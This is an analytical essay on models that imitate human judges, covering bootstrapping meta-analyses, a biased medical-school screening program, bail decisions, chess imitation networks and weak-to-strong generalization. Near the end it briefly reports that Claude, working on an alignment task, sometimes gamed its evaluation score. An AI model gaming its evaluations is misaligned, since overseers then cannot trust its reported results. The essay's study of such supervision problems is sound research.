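Armstrong also describes three studies of production decisions, which he left out of the tally. Edward Bowman (1963) regressed managers' past decisions about output and staffing on the information they had at the time, at four companies that made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. He found that three of the four would have done better by following the resulting formula. Kunreuther (1969) calculated that a two-variable formula, based partly on what managers at an electronics firm told him, would have let the firm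 give better service with 25% less stock. Moskowitz (1974) had 86 managers make such decisions for a simulated factory, and none of them beat the model of his own decisions.

Consistency may be especially valuable in this kind of work. A manager who produces too much one month and too little the next pays for storage and then for overtime, even if average output is right. However, the results from real companies were calculated in hindsight, and they do not show what would have happened if the managers had let a formula make their decisions.

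### The average gain

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The models had an average validity of 0.64 and the judges 0.55.

That gap of 0.09 comes mostly from novices in laboratories. About four-fifths of the settings were laboratory experiments, and in most settings participants practised over repeated rounds. Many of the papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. This is reasonable when an experimenter has constructed the right answer as a weighted sum plus chance. But in such a task there is nothing valid to know beyond the weights, so the model can hardly do worse than the judge. The average gain in field studies was 0.06.

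Karelaia and Hogarth then used regression to find which features of the task and the judge favour the model. Its advantage was greater when the outcome was more predictable and the judge less consistent, as the equation implies. It was also greater when the experimenter supplied the cues, when the cues overlapped little, and when the judge had little experience and no opportunity to learn. They suggest that overlapping cues help people because one cue can stand in for another. They also point out that only tests on new cases can really establish a model's validity.

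Kaufmann and Wittmann were stricter about realism and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. In the table, a positive gain means the models were more accurate.

| Tasks | Number | Mean gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Novice judges | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Expert judges | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
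| Criterion: a recorded outcome | 33 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Criterion: a test score | 15 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Criterion: another person's judgment | 4 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |

They count 42 tasks in the models' favour, but in the gains they list for each task, the model is ahead in 35, level to two decimal places in six and behind in 11.

The figure of 0.03 for experts is probably too high. Kaufmann and Wittmann also give the experts' average gain for each field, such as medicine or business, and the average of those, weighted by the number of judges, is just under 0.02. That is also the midpoint of their interval, so 0.03 may be a mistake. Their interval is wide because it depends on the number of judges. An interval based on how much the 32 listed gains vary runs from about −0.01 to 0.04, which still includes zero but makes a large average gain for experts unlikely.

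The novices' average also needs a correction. It includes gains of 0.73 and 0.67 from one study of eight students, although Camerer had put that study's gain at 0.08. Without that study, the average falls from 0.12 to 0.10.

The novices and experts mostly did different tasks, so their results don't establish that modelling helps novices and not experts. The novices guessed marathon times, judged the lengths of lines in an optical illusion and predicted how objects would move, while the experts diagnosed patients and assessed companies. Only two of the 35 studies gave both groups the same tasks. In one, ten clinicians and five students estimated people's IQs from summaries of their responses to an inkblot test, and both groups were more accurate than their models on average, by 0.14 to 0.19. In the other, two students and two experts forecast temperature and rainfall, and the average gain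 from modelling was zero on all four forecasts.

### Why the corrected figure is three times as large

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a gain of 0.23, which they consider more accurate than 0.07. It comes from correcting the data for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies. Kaufmann and colleagues explain the correction. They assume that the observed match of weights is lower than the true one according to

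observed G = S · √(a·b) · true G

where a is the reliability of the judgments, b is the reliability of the criterion, and S allows for a restricted range of cases. If a is 0.80, b is 0.70 and S is 1, the square root is 0.75, so an observed G of 0.60 becomes a true G of 0.80.

This is partly sound, because if supervisors' ratings are an error-prone measure of job performance, both judges and models will predict real performance better than they predict the ratings. But correcting for this error divides both validities by the same number. Increasing the gain from 0.07 to 0.23 would mean dividing by 0.30, which implies that the ratings have a reliability of only 0.09. The correction used must therefore be raising the models' validity much more than the judges'.

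The likely reason is how the formula handles the judges' noise. G is the correlation between two weighted sums, and regression has already kept most of the noise out of both. When there are few cases, noise makes the weights less precise and so lowers G somewhat, but the formula treats G as if it came from the raw judgments. It therefore appears to count the removal of the same noise twice in the model's favor.

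The corrected figure covers only 44 of the tasks, and Kaufmann and Wittmann say it is not directly comparable with the uncorrected one. They conclude from the corrected figures that experts benefit more than novices. But the uncorrected gains printed beside those figures are 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, almost the reverse of their main results, so the expert and novice columns have probably been switched. The uncorrected average of 0.07 is the safer guide to what an organisation would gain by replacing its judges with models of them. If the judges are experts, the organisation should expect a smaller gain.

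### When the standard is another person's judgment

The last row of the table is the most relevant to training an AI system to judge as a person would. Only four of the 52 tasks used another person's judgment as the criterion. The average gain on those four was 0.03, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial loss.

In three of those four tasks, the gains were 0.08 for the physicians who rated heart failure, −0.05 for the general practitioners who decided on antidepressants, and 0.06 for the Oregon admissions committee. The fourth gain, 0.15, comes from an experiment in which 22 students saw a sequence of chips and decided which of two bags it had come from. The criterion there was a hypothetical judge, not a real person. Without that task, the average weighted by the number of judges drops to about −0.02. The larger review adds no evidence here, because Karelaia and Hogarth excluded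 studies in which one person's judgments were the criterion for another's.

Linear models might do worse against this kind of standard, because two doctors with the same training may share rules that no weighted sum can express, and any such rule raises C. A person's quick and considered judgments should have even more of these rules in common.

The simplest case is a judge whose quick judgments contain noise but no recurring shift. Let r be the correlation between two rounds of quick judgments of the same cases, and let R_e² be the share of the variation in the considered judgments that a weighted sum can capture. A single quick judgment then correlates √r with the considered one. A linear model fitted to a great many quick judgments correlates R_e with it. The model is closer to the considered judgment only if

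R_e² > r

Hoffman's two judges of intelligence are examples, if we define a judge's considered judgment as the average of many ratings. A weighted sum captured practically everything consistent in Judge 15's ratings, so the model would correlate almost 1 with the judge's considered judgment, compared with 0.94 for a single rating. Judge 18 followed some rule that a weighted sum could not express, so a single rating would be very slightly closer to the considered judgment than the model, at 0.914 against 0.907. A formula flexible enough to capture that rule would do better than either, given enough ratings to fit it.

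## Medical school admissions and bail decisions: what a model of past decisions keeps and discards

A formula flexible enough to capture every rule a judge follows will also capture the ones the judge should not follow. This happened in the early 1980s at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which used a computer program modelled on its admissions staff to choose whom to interview.

### The program at St George's

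Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, wrote the program. He also helped assess the school's 2,000 or more applications a year. The assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so the first screening decided the outcome for most applicants. Franglen had standard reasons for modelling a judge. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how his colleagues judged applications.

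Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* article, that Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices and kept revising the program until its results closely matched the selection panel's gradings. In 1979 both the staff and the program assessed the applicants, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

Accounts differ on how closely the program matched the panel. Lowry and Macpherson report a "90-95% correlation" with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the program and panel agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time, which is a different measure. A correlation of 0.90 would leave 19% of the variation in the gradings unexplained. If the figure instead means agreement on whom to interview, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel on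 about three-quarters of the applicants.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect for himself in November 1986. *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how he happened to pass the office of William Evans, an administrator who was entering applications into the program. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and higher scores were worse. Evans told him that the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum gives.

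Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote the next day to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The commission chose not to serve the school with a formal notice. The school tried to contact the people affected and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. The commission also recommended that staff who use such a program find out what it contains. It recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form, because nobody could monitor how schools treated minority applicants without one.

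### How consistency changed the bias

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected existing bias and introduced no new bias. Of the three parts of a quick judgment, it removed the noise and kept the recurring shift. Since Franglen matched the program to the panel as a whole, it would mainly have kept the penalties that most assessors shared.

Removing the noise can still change which applicants a bias hurts. Suppose that assessors take 15 points off for a foreign name and that their marks also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Anyone who scores at or above the cut-off gets an interview. The table shows an applicant's chance of an interview.

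| Applicant's merit | Assessors, no penalty | Assessors, penalty | Program, no penalty | Program, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points above the cut-off | 69% | 16% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 points above the cut-off | 98% | 69% | 100% | 100% |

An outstanding applicant with a foreign name is better off with the program, but a good one loses the small chance of admission that the assessors' inconsistency had allowed. The school had about 12 applicants for every place, so many good applicants would have been near the cut-off. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, a simulation study from December 2025, explores the same possibility in decisions that people and algorithms make together.

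The test that led the school to adopt the program could hardly have detected the problem. Sixty applicants are 3% of 2,000. If a program without penalties had selected those 60 for interview in place of 60 others, it would have differed from Franglen's on 6% of applicants. Its agreement with the panel could have been at most six percentage points lower, and a school that accepted anything between 90% and 95% might not have cared about the difference.

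Others noticed the penalties before Collier did. Evans raised the matter in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff questioned the use of names and birthplaces. Franglen answered that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. The rules probably did come from past data, but that justifies them only if the past decisions were sound.

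The program made the bias much easier to prove, and a written penalty is also easier to remove than a habit shared by a committee. Collier and Evans took only a few moments to enter the same form twice, once with an English name and once with a foreign one. A human assessor asked to mark both versions would have realised what was going on. The school's intake would not have revealed the bias, since 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that St George's was caught because it had written its own discrimination into a program.

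If Franglen had left out surname, birthplace and sex, the program would have dropped most of the penalty, except where other items on the form carried the same information. It would also have matched the panel's gradings slightly less well, and the discrimination would have appeared as extra unexplained variation in those gradings. Whether a model keeps a bias, or anything valuable in the judge's decisions, therefore depends on which cues the researcher gives it.

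### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known recent comparison of judges with a model of their own decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed bail decisions in New York. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. At the time of the study, New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court.

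*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes records of about 1.46 million cases from arrests made between November 2008 and November 2013. Excluding cases that ended at the first hearing or never required a decision about release left 758,027.

Kleinberg and colleagues first fitted a model to outcomes, combining many small decision trees to predict whether a released defendant would miss a court date. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The bail judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

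Comparing the model with the bail judges is difficult because the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing, like those of Oregon's rejected applicants. To get around this, the researchers relied on differences in leniency between judges, to whom the court schedule assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict ones release 80. The model then chooses ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. The remaining 80 all have recorded outcomes, so the researchers can compare their failure rate directly with that of the 80 whom the strict judges released.

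This method can only test the effect of jailing more people. To estimate what would happen if the model made all the decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, for example that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could cut what they call crime, which in New York mainly meant failures to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

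Disagreement between bail judges is a kind of noise, and this test would have been impossible without it. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) develops a theory in which noisy decisions act as accidental experiments. If selectors always reject a certain kind of applicant, no record shows how such applicants perform, but if they sometimes admit one by mistake, a model fitted to the results can learn that the selectors were wrong. In Cowgill's theory, algorithms can remove the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise they preserve the bias or make it worse. More noise would not have removed the bias at St George's, because Franglen matched the program to the panel's decisions and not to the students' later performance.

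### The bail judges against their own model

Kleinberg and colleagues then built a second model from the same recorded facts to predict whether the bail judges would release a defendant. They turned its predictions into a release rule that would jail first the defendants whom the judges were predicted to be most likely to jail. This is judgmental bootstrapping on a far larger scale than Goldberg's, with a more flexible formula.

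The model of the bail judges did better than the judges by every measure the researchers used, though it repeated their consistent errors. The model fitted to outcomes sets a rough upper limit on this gain. Both models rank defendants using the same facts, but only the outcome model's weights are chosen to predict missed court dates, so the model of the judges should not be able to beat the outcome model's reduction of about a quarter.

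The result is surprising because bail judges have much more information than the record contains. They see the defendant, hear from the lawyers and may learn whether any family has come to court. If they used this information well, they should have beaten a model that lacked it. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that whatever moves judges away from the model's predictions, whether mood or something striking about the defendant's appearance, is mostly noise. Two of them, Ludwig and Mullainathan, wrote in 2021 that the same judge treats cases differently from one day to the next.

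That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. If the model outperforms the bail judges, the noise in their departures from it did more harm than any private knowledge in those departures did good. The judges could still have known a good deal but decided too inconsistently to benefit from it. Goldberg's psychologists, for example, departed from a weighted sum in ways that had some validity, yet most of them still did worse than their models.

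The model was fitted to many bail judges together, like a single formula for all of a firm's assessors, so it averaged out the lasting disagreements between judges as well as each judge's own inconsistency.

### Other aims

Bail judges may have had goals other than preventing missed court dates. They might worry more about violence, or hesitate to jail someone who would lose a job. A model fitted to missed court dates doesn't account for these goals, so it could do better than the judges at preventing missed dates while making decisions they would rightly reject.

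Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. They found that their outcome model could also reduce other crimes, including violent ones, while reducing racial disparities in jailing. But such checks can cover only recorded information, and the records did not include who had children at home.

The objection is weaker against the model of the bail judges. If the judges are lenient towards young defendants, a model fitted to their decisions will reproduce that leniency, because age is in the record. The model loses one of the judges' aims only when that aim depends on facts missing from the record. Replacing the judges with a model of their own decisions therefore changes policy less than replacing them with a model of missed court dates, but it also offers less improvement.

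Rambachan and Ludwig tested bail judges' predictions by asking whether any set of aims, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions reasonable. Their main restriction is that the aims may depend only on a few recorded facts, such as the defendant's age or whether the charge is a felony. Everything else may affect the decision only by changing the predicted risk.

Under that restriction, a reasonable bail judge has a maximum acceptable risk for each group, such as young defendants charged with felonies, and releases everyone below it and jails everyone above it. So whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, the people released in one part of the group should not turn out riskier, on average, than the people jailed in another part.

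Again, we can't observe how many jailed defendants would have failed to appear, but the records of more lenient judges help set an upper limit. Suppose that for 100 young felony defendants with low-risk records, lenient bail judges release 95, of whom three fail to appear. Even if all five they jailed would have failed too, no more than eight of the 100 would fail if everyone were released. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 75, of whom two fail, so at most six of the 25 she jailed, or 24%, would have failed. If 35% of the young felony defendants with high-risk records whom she releases fail to appear, no private information about the defendants could justify her decisions, because the highest risk she accepts would have to be at least 35% for the high-risk group and at most 24% for the low-risk group.

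Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 busiest bail judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 of the cases analysed. They sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk and repeated the test with different assumptions about the judges' aims. At least five of the 25 judges failed. These judges did not distinguish enough between defendants with low-risk and high-risk records.

The Jerusalem Post, describing a later article by Rambachan that uses the same results, reports that the average bail judge makes such mistakes on 24% of defendants when the judge's aims may depend on both race and felony charges. It adds that letting a statistical rule decide could improve outcomes by 20%, counting both missed court dates and time in jail.

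These findings weaken the objection about aims but do not refute it. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data do not record. A single parent might be more likely to miss a hearing, and a bail judge might also be especially reluctant to jail them. Releasing that parent could be a considered choice, but the test would count it as evidence of a mistake. The data also predate a 2019 reform that changed when New York judges can set bail.

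The test is deliberately hard to fail, so passing it does not show that a bail judge predicts well or has useful private knowledge. Rambachan and Ludwig found that a statistical rule would do at least as well as the bail judges who failed, under a range of views about how harmful jail is relative to missed court dates. Rambachan is more cautious about replacing bail judges altogether, and is quoted in Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* as saying that the effects are ambiguous and depend on what the policy maker wants.

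The test also doesn't distinguish bias from noise. A bail judge who gives each factor a sensible weight but has large mood swings would fail it by releasing some dangerous defendants and jailing some safe ones. So would a calm judge who always gives criminal records too little weight. A model of past decisions would correct most of the first judge's mistakes but repeat the second's. The statistical rule that Rambachan and Ludwig propose is fitted to outcomes and could correct both kinds of mistake.

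### Error and knowledge look the same

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 20 of them would miss a court date if released. Two bail judges each jail 20 of the 100. One is swayed by mood, so on average only four of the 20 jailed would have missed court, and 16 of those released miss it. The other listens closely at the hearing and jails 12 of the defendants who would have missed court, so only eight of those released miss it.

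Models fitted to the two bail judges will be identical, because in both cases the records show identical defendants, 80% of whom were released. If the model must also jail 20, it has to pick them at random, and about 16 of those it releases will fail to appear. That is no more than under the moody judge, but twice as many as under the attentive one. The attentive judge routinely uses information missing from the records, and a broken-leg cue is an extreme example of such information.

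R_s does not help here, since mood and attention to unrecorded facts both lower it, and a high R_s does not guarantee good decisions either. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on about half a million decisions by 441 American asylum judges, proposes looking at how well a model can predict a decision before the judge has heard the case. If the predictions are very accurate, the judge may be consistent or may not be listening. Replacing a judge who doesn't listen with a model would reduce accuracy little, but only because the judge was already ignoring the hearing.

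A researcher needs evidence beyond a single set of decisions to tell the attentive judge from the moody one. If the outcomes are known, the researcher can check whether adding the judge's decision to a good formula improves its predictions, as it did for the Israeli army interviewers. Otherwise, the researcher can have the judge decide the same cases again, as Hoffman did, and see which departures from the model recur. This would have been easy at St George's, because the assessors saw only the written form and could have read it again. In a bail court, a second look at the file would leave out the hearing. Without what she heard the first time, the attentive judge might change her mind about many of the defendants and look as erratic as the moody one.

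## Chess players and weak supervisors: neural networks that outperform what they imitate

A large neural network can learn far more of a judge's habits than a weighted sum can, including the bad ones, and may remove only the noise in the judgments. Chess is a good test of whether removing the noise is still enough to outperform the judge. Websites store hundreds of millions of games by players of known strength, and the best chess programs, which are much stronger than any person, can score every move.

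### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a network that predicts the move a person will play, whether or not it is good. The data were games from Lichess, a free chess site where a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating is about 1500, and a tenth of players are above 2000.

The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each version receives the position and the last six moves by each side, and outputs the move with the highest predicted probability. It does not look ahead, because looking ahead made the predictions worse.

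On new games by players in these bands, the nine versions matched 46% to 53% of the moves. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, matched at most 41%. Each version best predicted players near its own band, usually those one band higher. That may mean the move a group typically chooses is slightly better than its typical member's play, though stronger players' moves are also easier to predict. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, a later network in the same series, matches 57.1% of moves on a test set where the original Maia matches 51.6%.

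Maia's developers say that each version plays better than the people it imitates. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Goldberg's composite judge also benefited because individual judges' mistakes averaged out.

The ratings of the nine versions' public accounts only partly support this. An undated Lichess page lists Maia 1100 at 1459 in blitz (fast games), about 300 points above its training band. Maia 1500 is rated 1662 on Lichess in slightly slower games, about 100 points above its band. But Lichess lists Maia 1900 at 1686 in blitz, more than 200 points below the players it learned from. These ratings are rough because they drift and depend on who chooses to play the program.

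Two opposing effects could explain the pattern. Averaging removes scattered blunders, which weak players make most often. But strong players also calculate several moves ahead, which Maia cannot do, so it fails to reproduce some of their skill. Karelaia and Hogarth similarly found that linear models outperformed novices by a good deal but experts hardly at all.

### The most probable move as a vote

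In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on written records of Lichess games, leaving out every player rated above a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included only the moves and the result of each game, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. If such a network plays above its ceiling, it cannot be copying some strong player in the data.

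Training pushes the network's probability for each move towards how often players choose that move. If 60% of players in some position would capture a pawn, a well-trained network gives the capture a probability of about 60%.

If the network then picks its moves at random using those probabilities, it is like choosing one of the players at random for each move and letting that player decide. The network's expected score in any position is the average of the players' expected scores, so it cannot be higher than the best player's score in that position. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network used this way never has a higher expected score overall than the best player it imitates, assuming that all the players face the same positions equally often.

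If the network always plays its most probable move instead of drawing one at random, it plays the move most players would choose, as if they had voted.

Suppose three players, Ann, Ben and Cara, face the same three positions, each with one good move and one tempting mistake. Each player makes the mistake in a different position.

| Position | Ann | Ben | Cara | Network's probability for the good move | Most probable move |
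|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mistake | good | good | 2/3 | good |
| 2 | good | mistake | good | 2/3 | good |
| 3 | good | good | mistake | 2/3 | good |

Each player gets two out of three positions right. A network trained on their moves also averages two out of three if it samples moves according to their predicted probabilities. If it always plays the most probable move, it gets all three right, which none of the players did.

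In a fourth position, Ann and Ben both fall for the same trap and only Cara avoids it, so the network gives the mistaken move a probability of 2/3. Choosing moves at random with the network's probabilities would avoid the trap a third of the time, but always choosing the most probable move never avoids it. Voting therefore makes a mistake shared by most of the players more frequent than it was among them.

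A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly the program favors the most probable move. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the program picks moves in proportion to them. At 0.5, a split of 2/3 to 1/3 becomes 80% to 20%, and at 0.25 it becomes 94% to 6%. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable move.

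At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. At high temperatures neither passed its ceiling, as the proof predicts. For the network with a ceiling of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It also raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Large gains in a few positions are consistent with the vote mainly removing occasional blunders.

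The argument also works for a single player, which brings it closer to Goldberg's models. Suppose a player finds the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 30 legal moves. The player then has a 13% chance of playing the best move and a 3% chance of playing each of the others. Given enough of this player's games, a network that always chose the most probable move would play perfectly. Real players' mistakes, however, are rarely random.

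### Where the gain disappeared

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that level. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those players were too alike. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips.

To check, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Choices varied most in the data with the 1000 ceiling and least in the data with the 1500 ceiling. This fits their explanation, but the measure covers little of the middle of the game, where most positions occur only once.

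A simpler possible explanation is that a network of this size, which has to work out the position from a list of moves, cannot play much better than about 1500 whatever it learns from. The other two networks also stopped at about that level. Training the same network on much stronger players would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with simulated experts, whose errors they could control. The experts wrote short texts about invented people and places. In one experiment, each expert had correct beliefs about 20% of the facts and random wrong beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the texts of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer.

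The vote can be right even when 80% of the voters are wrong, because the right answer needs only a plurality. About 20 of the 100 experts name the right answer to a given question, and the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones, so no wrong answer gets nearly as many votes.

Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions. They show that a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know, as when lawyers write more about law than others do. With enough specialists, their model was almost always right even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Formally, the people who are more likely to comment on a question must also tend to be more accurate on it. If an employer assigns cases to raters at random, this advantage disappears, because every rater is then equally likely to comment on every case.

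### The mistakes Maia keeps

Maia's predictions include mistakes that many players share. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked Maia for biases that chess writers have documented in people, and found most of them. For instance, Maia is biased toward captures and checks over quieter moves, and plays fewer moves on the edges of the board than Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. One expected bias, against moving pieces backwards, did not appear.

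Even some terrible blunders are common enough to predict. Anderson and colleagues report that when a player gives away a queen or makes a similar blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. The other blunders are closer to random.

Mistakes that vary across a group can also be habitual in one player. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs recognised individual players from a few games, and further training on one person's games made predictions for that person more accurate. A network tuned this way would learn that player's bad habits, which a network trained on the whole group averages away. It could therefore play worse than the group network even though it predicts that player more accurately.

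In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. They selected more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones, then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating. The network's activity contained information about the threat even when the network predicted that the player would overlook it.

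Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's last layer to predict the best move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14% to 83%. That figure is for positions that Maia-2 already gets right at high ratings, so ordinary play would improve less.

A network can contain the information it needs to avoid a mistake and still make the mistake, because its training rewards accurate imitation. Retraining the last layer worked because the target was no longer the weak players' moves. Similarly, fitting a formula to survival times used the cues that Einhorn's doctors had coded to predict the outcome instead of the doctors' judgments.

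### A strong student with a weak supervisor

The chess network learns nearly everything from the players it imitates, but a language model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on a new task, and may be better at the task than the person labelling the examples. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to train systems whose work they cannot reliably check.

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a stand-in for that problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see what it could do with good supervision.

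They score the student by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor gets 60% right and the large model gets 90% right when trained on correct labels, a student that gets 75% right has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also get 60% right, so it would recover none of the gap.

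Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. One was reward modelling, which meant predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
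| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Extra training on the text of the chatbot answers, without the preferences |

The confidence reward made the largest difference. It adds a term to the training objective that favours confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

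Students almost always did better than their supervisors. This may be partly because training removed scattered errors, as in chess. But Burns and colleagues stress that the student already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. The older models of judges started without such knowledge. Goldberg's formulas contained no information about psychosis except what the psychologists' ratings supplied.

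### Errors that are easy to copy

A small model gives the same probabilities whenever it is given the same text, so all its errors, unlike a person's, follow some rule. With unlimited examples, a sufficiently flexible student would learn that rule and recover none of the gap. In practice the student does better because it has limited data and the rule is often hard to learn, which makes errors with very intricate causes effectively random to it.

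Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of their supervisors' errors. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language questions and 5 more in reward modelling, but finding that peak requires knowing the correct answers. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can happen only if the students repeat some of the supervisors' mistakes.

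Suppose a supervisor gets 80 of every 100 yes-or-no questions right. If the 20 errors are random, every type of question still has mostly correct labels, and a student with enough examples can learn to answer all 100 correctly. If the supervisor instead gets the 20 longest questions wrong, the labels are just as accurate overall, but the student can learn to answer long questions incorrectly and score only 80.

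Burns and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, keeping the number of errors fixed and changing where they fell. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but quickly learned the pattern when the errors fell on the longest questions. In an extreme version, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence reward.

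The chess results also depended on the errors being scattered, so that the model could not predict them from its input. A model will learn errors that most players share, or that one supervisor repeats on the same kind of question.

The condition may be harder to meet with human raters than it was with OpenAI's small models. Larger students in these experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but they had not been trained to predict what a small language model would say. Language models do, however, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Burns and colleagues warn that future ones will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes.

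### Theory and experiments since 2025

These recovery rates date from 2023 and no longer reflect the best methods. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a comparison on two small open models. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of its model Claude then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

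That does not mean weak supervision is solved. The copies of Claude had access to a server that evaluated their attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Computing the share of the gap recovered requires correct answers, so the copies had help in searching for a good method that a supervisor without those answers would lack. Anthropic says Claude sometimes gamed the score in ways the researchers had not expected. The Decoder reports that the improvement vanished on a production model.

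Theorists have worked out more exactly when a student should beat its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration (whether, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident). It also warns against training the student for too long on the supervisor's labels, which is consistent with the falling accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw.

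Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, review the recent theory and extend it to several supervisors at once. In their simplest case the student is linear and errors count by their squares. The supervisor's error then splits into a part the student can express, which it inherits, and a part it cannot express, which it filters out. The student also has an error of its own, because it may be unable to express everything about the right answer. So

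supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + what the student cannot express of the right answer

The student outperforms its supervisor if the supervisor error it filters out is larger than the part of the right answer it cannot express. Similarly, Goldberg's models could outperform the judges they imitated only if the noise they removed outweighed the valid knowledge they lost.

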